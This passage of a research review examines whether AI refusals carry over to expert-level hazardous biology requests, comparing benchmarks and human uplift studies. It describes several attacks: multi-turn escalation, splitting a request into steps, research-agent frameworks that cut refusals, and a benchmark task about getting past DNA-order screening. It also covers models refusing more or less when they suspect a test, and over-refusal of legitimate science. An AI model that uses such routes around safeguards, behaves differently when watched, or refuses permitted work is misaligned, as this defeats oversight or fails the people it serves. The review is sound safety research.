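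OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards that kind of reply. If GPT-5.4 responds to a dangerous question with a safe overview and no apology, BioTIER counts the reply as a refusal and SciHazard counts it as an answer. This could explain much of the gap between 73.3% and 18.8%. It also fits SciHazard's finding that GPT-5.4's answers were the least harmful of any standard model's. Li and colleagues found only two errors when they checked their refusal detector against 500 labelled replies, but a detector that applies their definition of refusal accurately can still count a cautious overview as an answer.

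### Requests spread over several steps

Jiang and colleagues also tried an automated attack on 300 of their prompts, in which GPT-4.1 played a user who escalated gradually over as many as five turns. Compared with asking the question directly in a single message, the attack raised the violation rate from 25.0% to 94.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 46.3% to 92.7% for GPT-4.1 itself. The attacking model could also back up and try again after a refusal, so the rise is due both to repeated attempts and to spreading the request over several turns.

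Even without a hostile user, a research agent splits a question into subtasks, searches the web and combines the results into a report. When Li and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 inside WebThinker, an open-source research agent, its refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 53.7% to 12.1%. In DeerFlow, another research agent framework, the rate was 25.8%. The refusal rate for o3-mini fell from 73.2% to 41.7% in WebThinker and 34.2% in DeerFlow.

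The underlying model is the same in each comparison, so a difference in refusal training can't explain the drop. A plausible explanation is that the model works on fragments that look harmless in isolation. However, refusals of harmless questions also fell to zero in all four of these combinations, from 54.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 34.7% for o3-mini, so the frameworks may have made the models more likely to carry out any task. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B changed much less, from 64.9% to 59.2% in WebThinker and 52.5% in DeerFlow, so the effect also depends on the model.

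### Expert questions in disguise

FORTRESS (Knight et al., 2025) is another expert-written benchmark. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), it has 500 prompts about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime. Each prompt has a harmless version and its own checklist of about seven yes-or-no criteria, so a judging model can check for specific dangerous content instead of judging the response as a whole.

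The FORTRESS prompts are adversarial as well as expert. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses them alongside WildJailbreak's disguised requests to test responses to harmful prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which applies the same design to South Korean geopolitics, describes prompts that use tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals. A model that fails on such a prompt may have been misled by the disguise, as the WildTeaming models were, rather than by the specialist content. FORTRESS scores are therefore better evidence of how a system responds to skilled attackers than of how it responds to a plain expert question.

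The Palmyra report also shows that adding a system message raised the model's safety score on the adversarial prompts from 58.4 to 67.0 out of 100, without any retraining. The message is a block of standing instructions that the developer's servers add to every conversation. With it, the model scored 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless twins. All of these scores are the developer's measurements of its own model.

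### Chemistry and computer security

Most of this evidence concerns biology. SoSBench reports chemistry results separately, with violation rates from 10.8% to 90.4% across 26 general-purpose models. But Jiang and colleagues chose the chemicals with the highest flammability and instability ratings in a fire-safety standard, without considering toxicity. The chemistry score therefore indicates how models respond to technical questions about explosive and flammable materials, but is weak evidence of how they respond to questions about toxic chemical weapons.

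SciHazard draws on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its main results combine chemistry with 11 other disciplines. BioTIER includes biological toxins but no general chemistry. SecureBio says in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that it plans to add chemical, radiological and nuclear topics to the benchmark.

There is even less evidence on computer security. SoSBench and BioTIER do not include it as a subject. SciHazard includes computer science questions based partly on reports of real cyberattacks, but its main results do not separate these from questions on law or medicine.

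Computer security would be a good place to test carry-over because public refusal data already includes blunt requests about hacking. If a model failed to refuse a specialist cyber question, that would suggest the cause was the question's wording or detail rather than an unfamiliar subject.

Such a benchmark would be hard to label, however. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing cybersecurity requests by topic is too crude because the same help can serve both attackers and defenders. It proposes rating each request on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence, and leaves developers to decide how much risk to accept. Two developers could therefore apply the framework consistently and still refuse different requests. A single list of cyber prompts that every model should refuse would penalise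 at least one of them for its policy, regardless of how well its model's refusals had carried over to expert-level questions.

### What an answered prompt shows

Marshall and colleagues treat the share of prompts answered as an upper limit on the dangerous information a user could obtain. A system's answer may be wrong, contain nothing a search engine would not have found, or be impossible for a person to use.

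Li and colleagues try to measure what lies below that limit. They score each reply as

harm = severity × answered × (executability + new risk) / 8

Each question has a severity from 1 to 5. "Answered" is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. Two other ratings run from 1 to 4: executability reflects whether the steps are complete enough to carry out, and new risk reflects how difficult the information would be to find elsewhere. For a question of severity 4, a vague reply that repeats common knowledge and rates 1 on both scales scores 1, while a complete, hard-to-find procedure that rates 4 on both scores 4. A refusal rate would count both replies as the same failure.

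By this measure, models that refuse more often do not always give milder answers. o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions, but its remaining replies had an average harm score of 3.37, compared with 1.78 for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on a brittle barrier and is dangerous once a request gets past it. They may be right, but the two averages cover different sets of questions, because o3 answered fewer than one in five and GPT-5.4 answered more than four in five. If refusals count as zero, o3 is safer on average across all the hazardous questions, with a score of 0.60 compared with 1.44 for GPT-5.4.

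Harm is also difficult for people to judge. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rated each of 173 replies, spending almost an hour and a half on each reply. Their agreement on a single rating of overall harm was only moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect). They agreed much more when they rated executability (0.81) and new risk (0.77) separately. Benchmarks in which a model gives one quick verdict on harm therefore use the kind of rating on which experts agree least.

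Automated judges can miss technical errors in harmful replies and give too much weight to safety warnings. Li and colleagues changed critical values in harmful replies, such as temperatures and concentrations, so that the procedures would no longer work. Scores from judges that give a single overall rating hardly changed. The average score from the SciHazard method, which checks a reply against retrieved evidence, fell further, but only by 27%. Adding safety warnings while leaving the harmful content intact lowered the average score from StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, by 54%.

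## Paired tests that separate wording from hazard

Hazardous questions usually differ from harmless ones in wording as well as danger, as they do in Marshall and colleagues' BioTIER, so either difference could explain a gap in refusal rates. Paired tests reduce this ambiguity by keeping the wording of a task fixed while changing how dangerous it is, or by comparing harmless tasks full of alarming words with dangerous tasks written in bland ones.

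*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without alarming words. The refusal rate was 100% for harmful prompts with either wording, 59% for harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and 8% for harmless prompts that did not. This is evidence that refusals don't depend only on wording. But a model can respond to harm only if it detects the harm, which is harder in specialist tasks.

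### One task, three targets

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts and gave them to 19 models in May 2026. Within each set, the task stays the same and the target protein changes:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no known security concern.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that needs high-containment laboratories, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
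- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that needs maximum containment or is a "select agent", meaning that US law restricts who may hold it.

Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of judging models classified the replies. The paper defines its headline refusal rate inconsistently, but its tables count both outright refusals and replies that deflect the request. By that measure, the average rate was 20.0% for benign targets, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across all 141 prompts. The table shows nine of these models, and its last column gives results for a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts.

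| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three | J | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.677 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 100% |
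| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 0.064 | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

The J column is Youden's J, a measure that comes from the study of medical tests. It subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. Weidener and colleagues treat refusing a dual-use prompt as a detection and refusing a benign one as a false alarm:

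J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, 0 if it refuses both equally often, and below 0 if it refuses benign prompts more often.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have fairly similar overall refusal rates, at 74.6% and 65.8%, but by this measure GPT-5.5 does worse on both benign and dual-use prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses 100% of dual-use prompts and 32.3% of benign ones, so its J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.677. GPT-5.5 refuses 87.7% of dual-use prompts and 57.9% of benign ones, so its J is 0.298.

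J can also fall when a system refuses more. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, but J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals could not improve J. Of the 23 prompts that only the newer version usually refused, 21 had benign targets.

### What the change of target tests

A high J shows that a system's refusals depend on the target, but not that they are based on knowledge of why the target is dangerous. A filter that only checks prompts against a list of controlled pathogens and toxins could score 1. The prompts may make such filtering easy. Weidener and colleagues report that no technical keyword appears in only one tier, but in the example they print, the dual-use prompt labels its target a toxin and a "select agent", while the benign prompt names an ordinary human protein. The tasks in that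 example also differ slightly in phrasing and in the software they mention, so the wording is only roughly constant.

Names can't explain all the refusals, though. With human proteins as the targets, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of structure-prediction prompts and 83.6% of enzyme-design prompts. Weidener and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result. But each type of task has its own vocabulary, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out keywords as the cause without rewording the prompts.

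It is also unclear whether a system should refuse the dual-use prompts. Their tier depends on the target's regulatory status, not on what the request would achieve, and the prompts keep a legitimate research context. The printed example is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, the kind of molecule a scientist might develop as an antidote. BioSecBench-Refusal classifies a very similar task as routine research: designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin. Refusing would therefore raise a model's J on one benchmark and count as needless strictness on the other. Weidener and colleagues say that experts would have to review the prompts to establish which refusals were warranted.

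The 15 openly harmful prompts avoid this problem. They concern the same kinds of dangerous target but explicitly aim to increase a harmful property and have no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these prompts and 17.0% of the dual-use ones, while Nemotron 3 Super refused 89.3% of the harmful prompts and 6.8% of the dual-use ones. Specialist subject matter did not stop either system from refusing when the harmful aim was explicit. Their low refusal rates on the dual-use prompts could mean that they missed a hazard or correctly judged the work legitimate.

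GPT-5.4 Mini shows the opposite pattern, with 10.7% on the openly harmful prompts and 42.1% on the dual-use ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference. For the 15 prompts, a program looked for refusal phrases near the start of each reply, so it could miss replies that deflected the request without refusing outright. Such replies made up 14.9% of the model's answers to dual-use prompts.

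Counting only refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged, incomplete answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how useful those answers were, but note that such answers can range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless related information.

The Claude results reflect Anthropic's whole service, so they don't isolate the effect of its models' training. Of 2,223 refusals from the four Claude models, 2,218 received the same reason label, which Weidener and colleagues think points to standard refusal templates. On the openly harmful prompts, every Anthropic refusal was a content-filter block.

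### Does a professional setting change the answer?

Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives suggests that professional framing should make models refuse less often. Weidener and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the system message. They gave five models 36 of the prompts under four alternatives to their original neutral instruction. One had no instruction, one told the model to act as a senior researcher who exercises judgement about dual-use risks, one described the user as a credentialed scientist, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt.

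| Model | Neutral | None | Model as researcher | User vouched for | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

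Across the four alternatives, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. The instruction to refuse when in doubt accounts for most of the larger ranges. Without it, refusal rates did not change for Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro, and they varied by 10.6 points for DeepSeek R1. The experiment therefore shows that a direct order to be cautious can have a large effect on some models, but it provides much less evidence about professional framing.

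The small range for the Anthropic models is also partly a ceiling effect. Both refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every instruction, so only their answers to benign prompts could change. Vouching for the user raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%. The paper describes the confidence intervals for these rates as non-overlapping, but the intervals it prints overlap. Each rate comes from only 12 prompts, each run five times, so the increase could be partly chance.

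Studies in other fields have found effects in the same direction. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "I'm a defense lawyer" to harmless legal requests. With these statements, four small open-weight models refused 2 to 20 times as often. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), suggests that harmless requests on legal topics are already close to what the models have learned to refuse, and that adding a claim of authority triggers the refusal. The effect was much weaker in German than in French.

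In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people defending computer networks, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation (for instance, by saying the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of those that did not. Among requests with security-sensitive keywords, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%. People may mention authorisation more often when a task is riskier, so the researchers also rewrote refused requests without the mention. This lowered the refusal rate on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be due to chance, because a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes accept the same request after refusing it.

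These models may have learned to associate claims of authority with attackers, who often make such claims. That would fit the WildTeaming result, in which a model came to treat a disguise itself as a sign of harm.

But the legal and cyber studies used legitimate requests, so they show only that professional framing can increase over-refusal, not whether it makes a model more willing to answer a hazardous expert-level query. RefusalBench had the right kind of prompts to test that, but the Anthropic models were already refusing all the higher-risk ones, and two of the other models refused almost none.

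### Alarming words and hidden hazards

In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues compared 61 harmless, routine tasks with 46 dangerous ones. The routine tasks sound dangerous, often because they contain words such as "pathogen" or "toxin", while the dangerous ones sound harmless because the hazard is in an attached file. For example, one user wants to produce an unnamed protein whose sequence shows that it is toxic.

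The results, published in July 2026, cover 16 configurations, each combining a model with a program that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. In most configurations, the provider filter caused more refusals than the model did.

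Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hidden hazards (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. They suggest that even the bland requests contain technical phrases, such as "protein expression", that a filter might recognise.

The correlation only weakly supports that inference. It would also appear if every system ignored wording and judged only the danger of a task, with some errors, and the systems differed only in how much danger they tolerated. Strict systems would then refuse more tasks of both kinds, and lenient systems fewer. The 16 configurations are also not independent. They use ten models from four companies, and eight run Anthropic models, so much of the correlation could reflect differences between companies' policies.

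The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence. A system that responded only to danger should refuse the hidden hazards more often, provided it could detect them. A filter that screens a request before the agent opens the attached file can judge only the request's wording. The gap also widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3. That fits an effect of wording, since work with more dangerous organisms involves more alarming names. But this work is also riskier, so a cautious developer might want more of it refused.

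The two sets are not matched task by task, so they may differ in more than wording and hazard. A stronger test would use the same request twice, with a harmless file attached in one run and a hazardous file in the other. If the system refused both equally often, its refusals would not depend on the hazard. Outsiders can't easily try this with the existing benchmark, because its public release contains only two example tasks.

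The team also has a view on what the results should change. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post by LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the study, argues that current refusals disrupt legitimate work. It quotes Patrick Boyle, a co-author from the other company, American Wetware, who calls his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". This view doesn't undermine the counts, but it is a reason to look closely at how the study interprets them.

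### Asking the model to judge the risk

Wintermute and colleagues also told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them only to decide whether to accept it, not to carry it out. To get credit for refusing a hidden hazard, an agent had to name a risk that matched a human reviewer's.

GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards in this format, compared with 13% when given only the task. If each rate covers three runs of all 46 tasks, correct refusals rose from 18 of 138 runs to between 20 and 27. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because provider filters blocked so many requests that few decisions by the models themselves remained.

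Asking for a judgement also made GPT-5.5 refuse more legitimate tasks. In one configuration, the model itself refused 20% of routine tasks in this format, compared with a reported 4% when it received tasks directly. The filter blocked 40% in both cases. On these figures, refusals of legitimate tasks rose more than detection of hidden hazards, so some of the extra detections may come from greater caution rather than better analysis.

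Rewriting requests about scientific misconduct had a larger effect. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested eight models on 50 requests for each kind of change. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%. The two figures may not measure quite the same behaviour, since a model can call an action unacceptable without refusing a task.

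Two smaller changes left the request for help in place. Stating the facts that the user wanted to conceal raised refusals from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's motive raised them from 55% to 63%. The models recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct but did not refuse all of those, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate inside a model. Misconduct is easier to recognise than a hazard in a protein sequence, so these effects may not be the same size in biology.

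### Requests divided into steps

A hazardous project can consist of several tasks that are each useful for ordinary research. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks from one such project: designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Each of the eight models attempted each task ten times. The table shows the refusal rate for each of six models. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3.5, refused none of the attempts.

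| Model | Designing fragments | Getting past order checks | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 100% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues wrote the prompt about order checks to conceal its purpose, but four models still refused at least 90% of attempts. They conclude that the models noticed that the task was dual-use. If so, this is evidence that some systems can refuse a technical request that doesn't state a harmful aim. But Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check it for remaining surface cues. Their count also combines model refusals with blocks by provider filters.

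The rates for fragment design are harder to interpret. The technique is standard in molecular biology, and the prompt gives no harmful purpose. The Claude models may be over-refusing, or they may be refusing because such a task could be one step in a longer harmful process.

ABC-Bench does not show whether dividing a request makes refusal less likely. Liu and colleagues tested each task separately, without showing any model the whole chain, and never asked for the complete project in a single request. To test this, researchers could give a model the same project both whole and in parts, ideally with the earlier parts still visible in the conversation.

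Studies of agents that operate computers and phones offer some indirect evidence. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that when two Claude 4.5 models refused, they mostly did so at the first step, and that dividing a task into subtasks could obscure its intent. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone agents and found higher refusal rates over a whole task than at the first step. A longer task gives an agent more chances to notice a problem but can leave each instruction with less context, so its effect on refusals probably depends on what the agent can see at each step.

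The phone study also found that most commercial agents seldom reacted when an ordinary-looking action served a harmful aim. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of online fraud tasks. Both are everyday harms, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't easily explain the difference.

### Prompts that look like tests

The wording of a prompt can also show that it comes from a benchmark. ABC-Bench's published prompts include a list of available tools, an instruction to put the answer between special tags, and a warning that a machine will read it. A model might refuse such prompts less often because they look like a test of ability, and its refusal rate on the benchmark would then understate how often it refuses real users.

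In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied this in Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They chose the 55 harmful FORTRESS prompts that most often led the model to mention a test, ran each one 500 times, and sorted the runs by what the model wrote.

| What the model wrote about being tested | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
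| A test of its capabilities | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |
| Both | 54.1% |

The model answered far more often when it mentioned a capability test than when it mentioned a safety test. But it refused more often when it mentioned a capability test than when it mentioned no test, so these results don't support the idea that a test-like prompt makes a model more willing to answer than it would be in ordinary use.

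Some prompts may be more likely than others to cause both a refusal and a remark about safety testing. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap, to 48.7% for capability tests and 73.6% for safety tests, but does not remove it. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect. Their paper contradicts itself about the direction of that effect, so the experiment can't settle the question. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises experiments on other models, which suggest that altering a model's internal representation of being tested changes how often it answers harmful requests.

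BioSecBench-Refusal's judging format could have a related bias, because the agent is told that biosecurity may be at issue. An agent that infers from this that it is being tested for safety might refuse more for that reason alone, which could account for some of GPT-5.5's extra refusals. Reading GPT-5.5's reasoning would help to check this but would not rule it out, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

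## Human studies and expert red-teaming

Benchmarks and paired tests use prompts written in advance. Human studies let participants ask follow-up questions, compare several models and look things up elsewhere, as people working on a real project can. But most of these studies measure uplift, the gain in a person's performance from using a model compared with a control such as internet search alone. Few count refusals, and in some the researchers switched safeguards off.

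### Novices with several models to choose from

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether language models help people with little biology experience solve difficult biology problems. Participants worked on computers ("in silico") and did no laboratory work. The team is different from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the fine-tuning experiments. Most of its members worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

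Ten of the 57 participants had no background in science or engineering. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they could use only the rest of the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, either with or without models. The eight task sets had time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours. The available models dated from mid-2025 or earlier and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

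Novices with models had 4.16 times the controls' odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a slightly smaller factor, roughly 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
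| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| ABC-Bench, designing fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | none reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | none reported |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the tests in the first two rows.

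Specialists had written the questions, so the novices also didn't have to work out what to ask. By the study's coding, about four in five participants asked a model directly for an answer at some point, for instance by pasting in the question. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

### Where the 89.6% comes from

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information despite safeguards, but the appendix shows that there was no survey question about this difficulty.

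After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. Those with model access had eight questions to guide them, none of which mentioned refusals or safeguards. The closest was about times when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". A language model then labelled the responses using a list of codes, one of which covered struggling with safety filters or refusals. It gave that code to 10.4% of participants with model access. The remaining 89.6% were counted as having had little difficulty, and would include anyone who met several refusals but didn't write about them.

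The denominator is also unclear. According to the table's caption, the figures come from 57 participants, but no group of 57 or fewer could produce the published percentages. A group of 77 could, with 8 people making up 10.4% and the other 69 making up 89.6%. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, for example once for each task set, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

Another code, "LLM refusal", appears in the results but not in the published codebook. It applied to 24.7% of participants with model access and 22.1% of the controls. The controls had no model that could refuse them, so the code can't be a good measure of how many refusals participants met. The researchers' software logged nearly all the messages that participants sent to models, so a direct count of refusals may have been possible, but the paper doesn't give one.

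When Zhang and colleagues gave the Long-Form Virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers note that models also refused on other task sets. Long-Form Virology was the only set on which model access did not help the novices, and refusals may be part of the reason. But every participant received the research paper that the task was based on, so the controls needed less help than usual. The instructions also mistakenly left out a required section.

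Low scores aren't evidence of refusals either. Both groups scored zero on the ABC-Bench task about getting past checks on DNA orders, but the task may have been too hard. Claude Opus 4 usually refused it when Liu and colleagues tested the model, yet one participant with model access wrote that they never felt particularly stuck on it.

In addition, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had the strictest filter and came out halfway through the study. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, as of September 2025, the company applied its real-time filter for weapons-related content only to the Claude Opus 4 family.

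### Dual-use questions are not weapons requests

The questions Zhang and colleagues used don't support a claim as strong as their conclusion that current safeguards hardly mitigate dangerous use of models in biology. Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about why a laboratory procedure went wrong, and other sets cover molecular biology techniques, reading figures from papers and general academic knowledge. One participant's notes are about how a parasite spreads, and another's are about whether a medicine lowers pressure or keeps it within a normal range.

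A developer can decide in advance that a model should refuse overt weapons requests, because their harmful aim is explicit. Most people who ask about a failed cell culture are students or working scientists, and the question doesn't reveal their aim, so the developer may intend the model to answer. Unlike BioTIER, Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't label which questions a model should refuse, so an answered question could be a failed refusal or a correct decision to help.

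Many of the questions were also multiple-choice. Epifantsev and colleagues found that telling a small model to answer with a letter almost eliminated its refusals, so the format alone might have made refusals less likely if participants pasted the questions in unchanged.

The study shows that novices could get a great deal of help with dual-use biology from mid-2025 models, and that few of them complained about safeguards. This is concerning if the same knowledge is useful for weapons. The study doesn't show how those models would have responded if the same people had asked for help making a weapon.

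The paper also suggests that plausible but misleading answers would deter determined users better than refusals do. This is speculation, because no group in the study received deliberately misleading answers. The tactic would also mislead legitimate scientists.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with no teacher and no written protocols.

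Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a non-pathogenic virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

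The model group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the team added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate a gain of about 1.4 times for a typical task, but the uncertainty range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no gain.

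The trial ran with safety classifiers disabled, so provider filters could not have caused the weak result. The paper does not report whether the models also lacked refusal training, and its main text gives no count of refusals. The materials were harmless, so there would have been little reason to refuse. Today's filters might still have blocked some of the work, since Wintermute and colleagues found that some systems refused most of the routine biology tasks in their study.

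Hong and colleagues offer a few explanations for why models do well on biology tests but gave novices so little measurable help. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a novice in a laboratory must work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, for example, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The model group submitted its first orders sooner but did not get them right any more often.

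If novices write in plain language, their hazardous questions may look more like the blunt requests in public refusal data than experts' questions do. Refusals learned from that data might then work better on novices, who need the most help, than on people who already know enough to phrase a technical question. The trial can't test this, because its participants weren't asking for anything harmful.

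### Why uplift and refusal can move separately

Neither study's main result is a refusal rate, and uplift can't stand in for one. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that a person asks one question per task and that the model is equally likely to refuse any of them:

uplift = (1 − refusal rate) × (success with an answer − success without one)

A model that refuses more often can still give more uplift. Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time without help. One model never refuses, but its answers are poor and raise success only to 10%, an uplift of 5 percentage points. A second model refuses 80% of questions, but the answers it does give raise success to 55%, so its overall uplift is 0.2 × 50, or 10 points.

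In the laboratory trial, filters were off and the measured uplift was small, which fits the first model. This suggests that 2025 models had limited practical value to novices over eight weeks, but it isn't evidence that their refusals work. A large uplift on dual-use questions also doesn't prove that refusals have failed if the developer meant the model to answer those questions.

The formula also leaves out what people do after a refusal. Someone with access to several models can ask another one, so any single model's refusal rate may have little effect on what they achieve. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants several models for this reason.

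### Early red-teaming in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early public example of red-teaming (probing a system for harmful answers) in biology. In an hour-long class at MIT, three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and pointed to published protocols.

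Soice and colleagues report that the chatbots gave most of this freely and occasionally warned against misuse. They conclude that refusal training at the time was inadequate. That fits the idea that refusals learned from blunt requests don't carry over to technical questions, particularly when users ask about one stage at a time.

But the exercise was too informal to show this. The groups used a mixture of chatbots, only some of which had refusal training, and the paper doesn't report which chatbot gave which answer or how many requests were refused. There was no control group, so nobody knows what the students could have found with a search engine in the same hour. Soice and colleagues describe the exercise as qualitative, without replicated prompts or detailed records, and acknowledge that the chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

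*Propaganda or Science*, a forum post criticising early claims about AI and bioterrorism, argues that such claims must show both that people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere and that lacking it is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. An internet-only control group addresses the first requirement. The second is harder to test because making a weapon takes more than information.

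### What developers, governments and RAND have published

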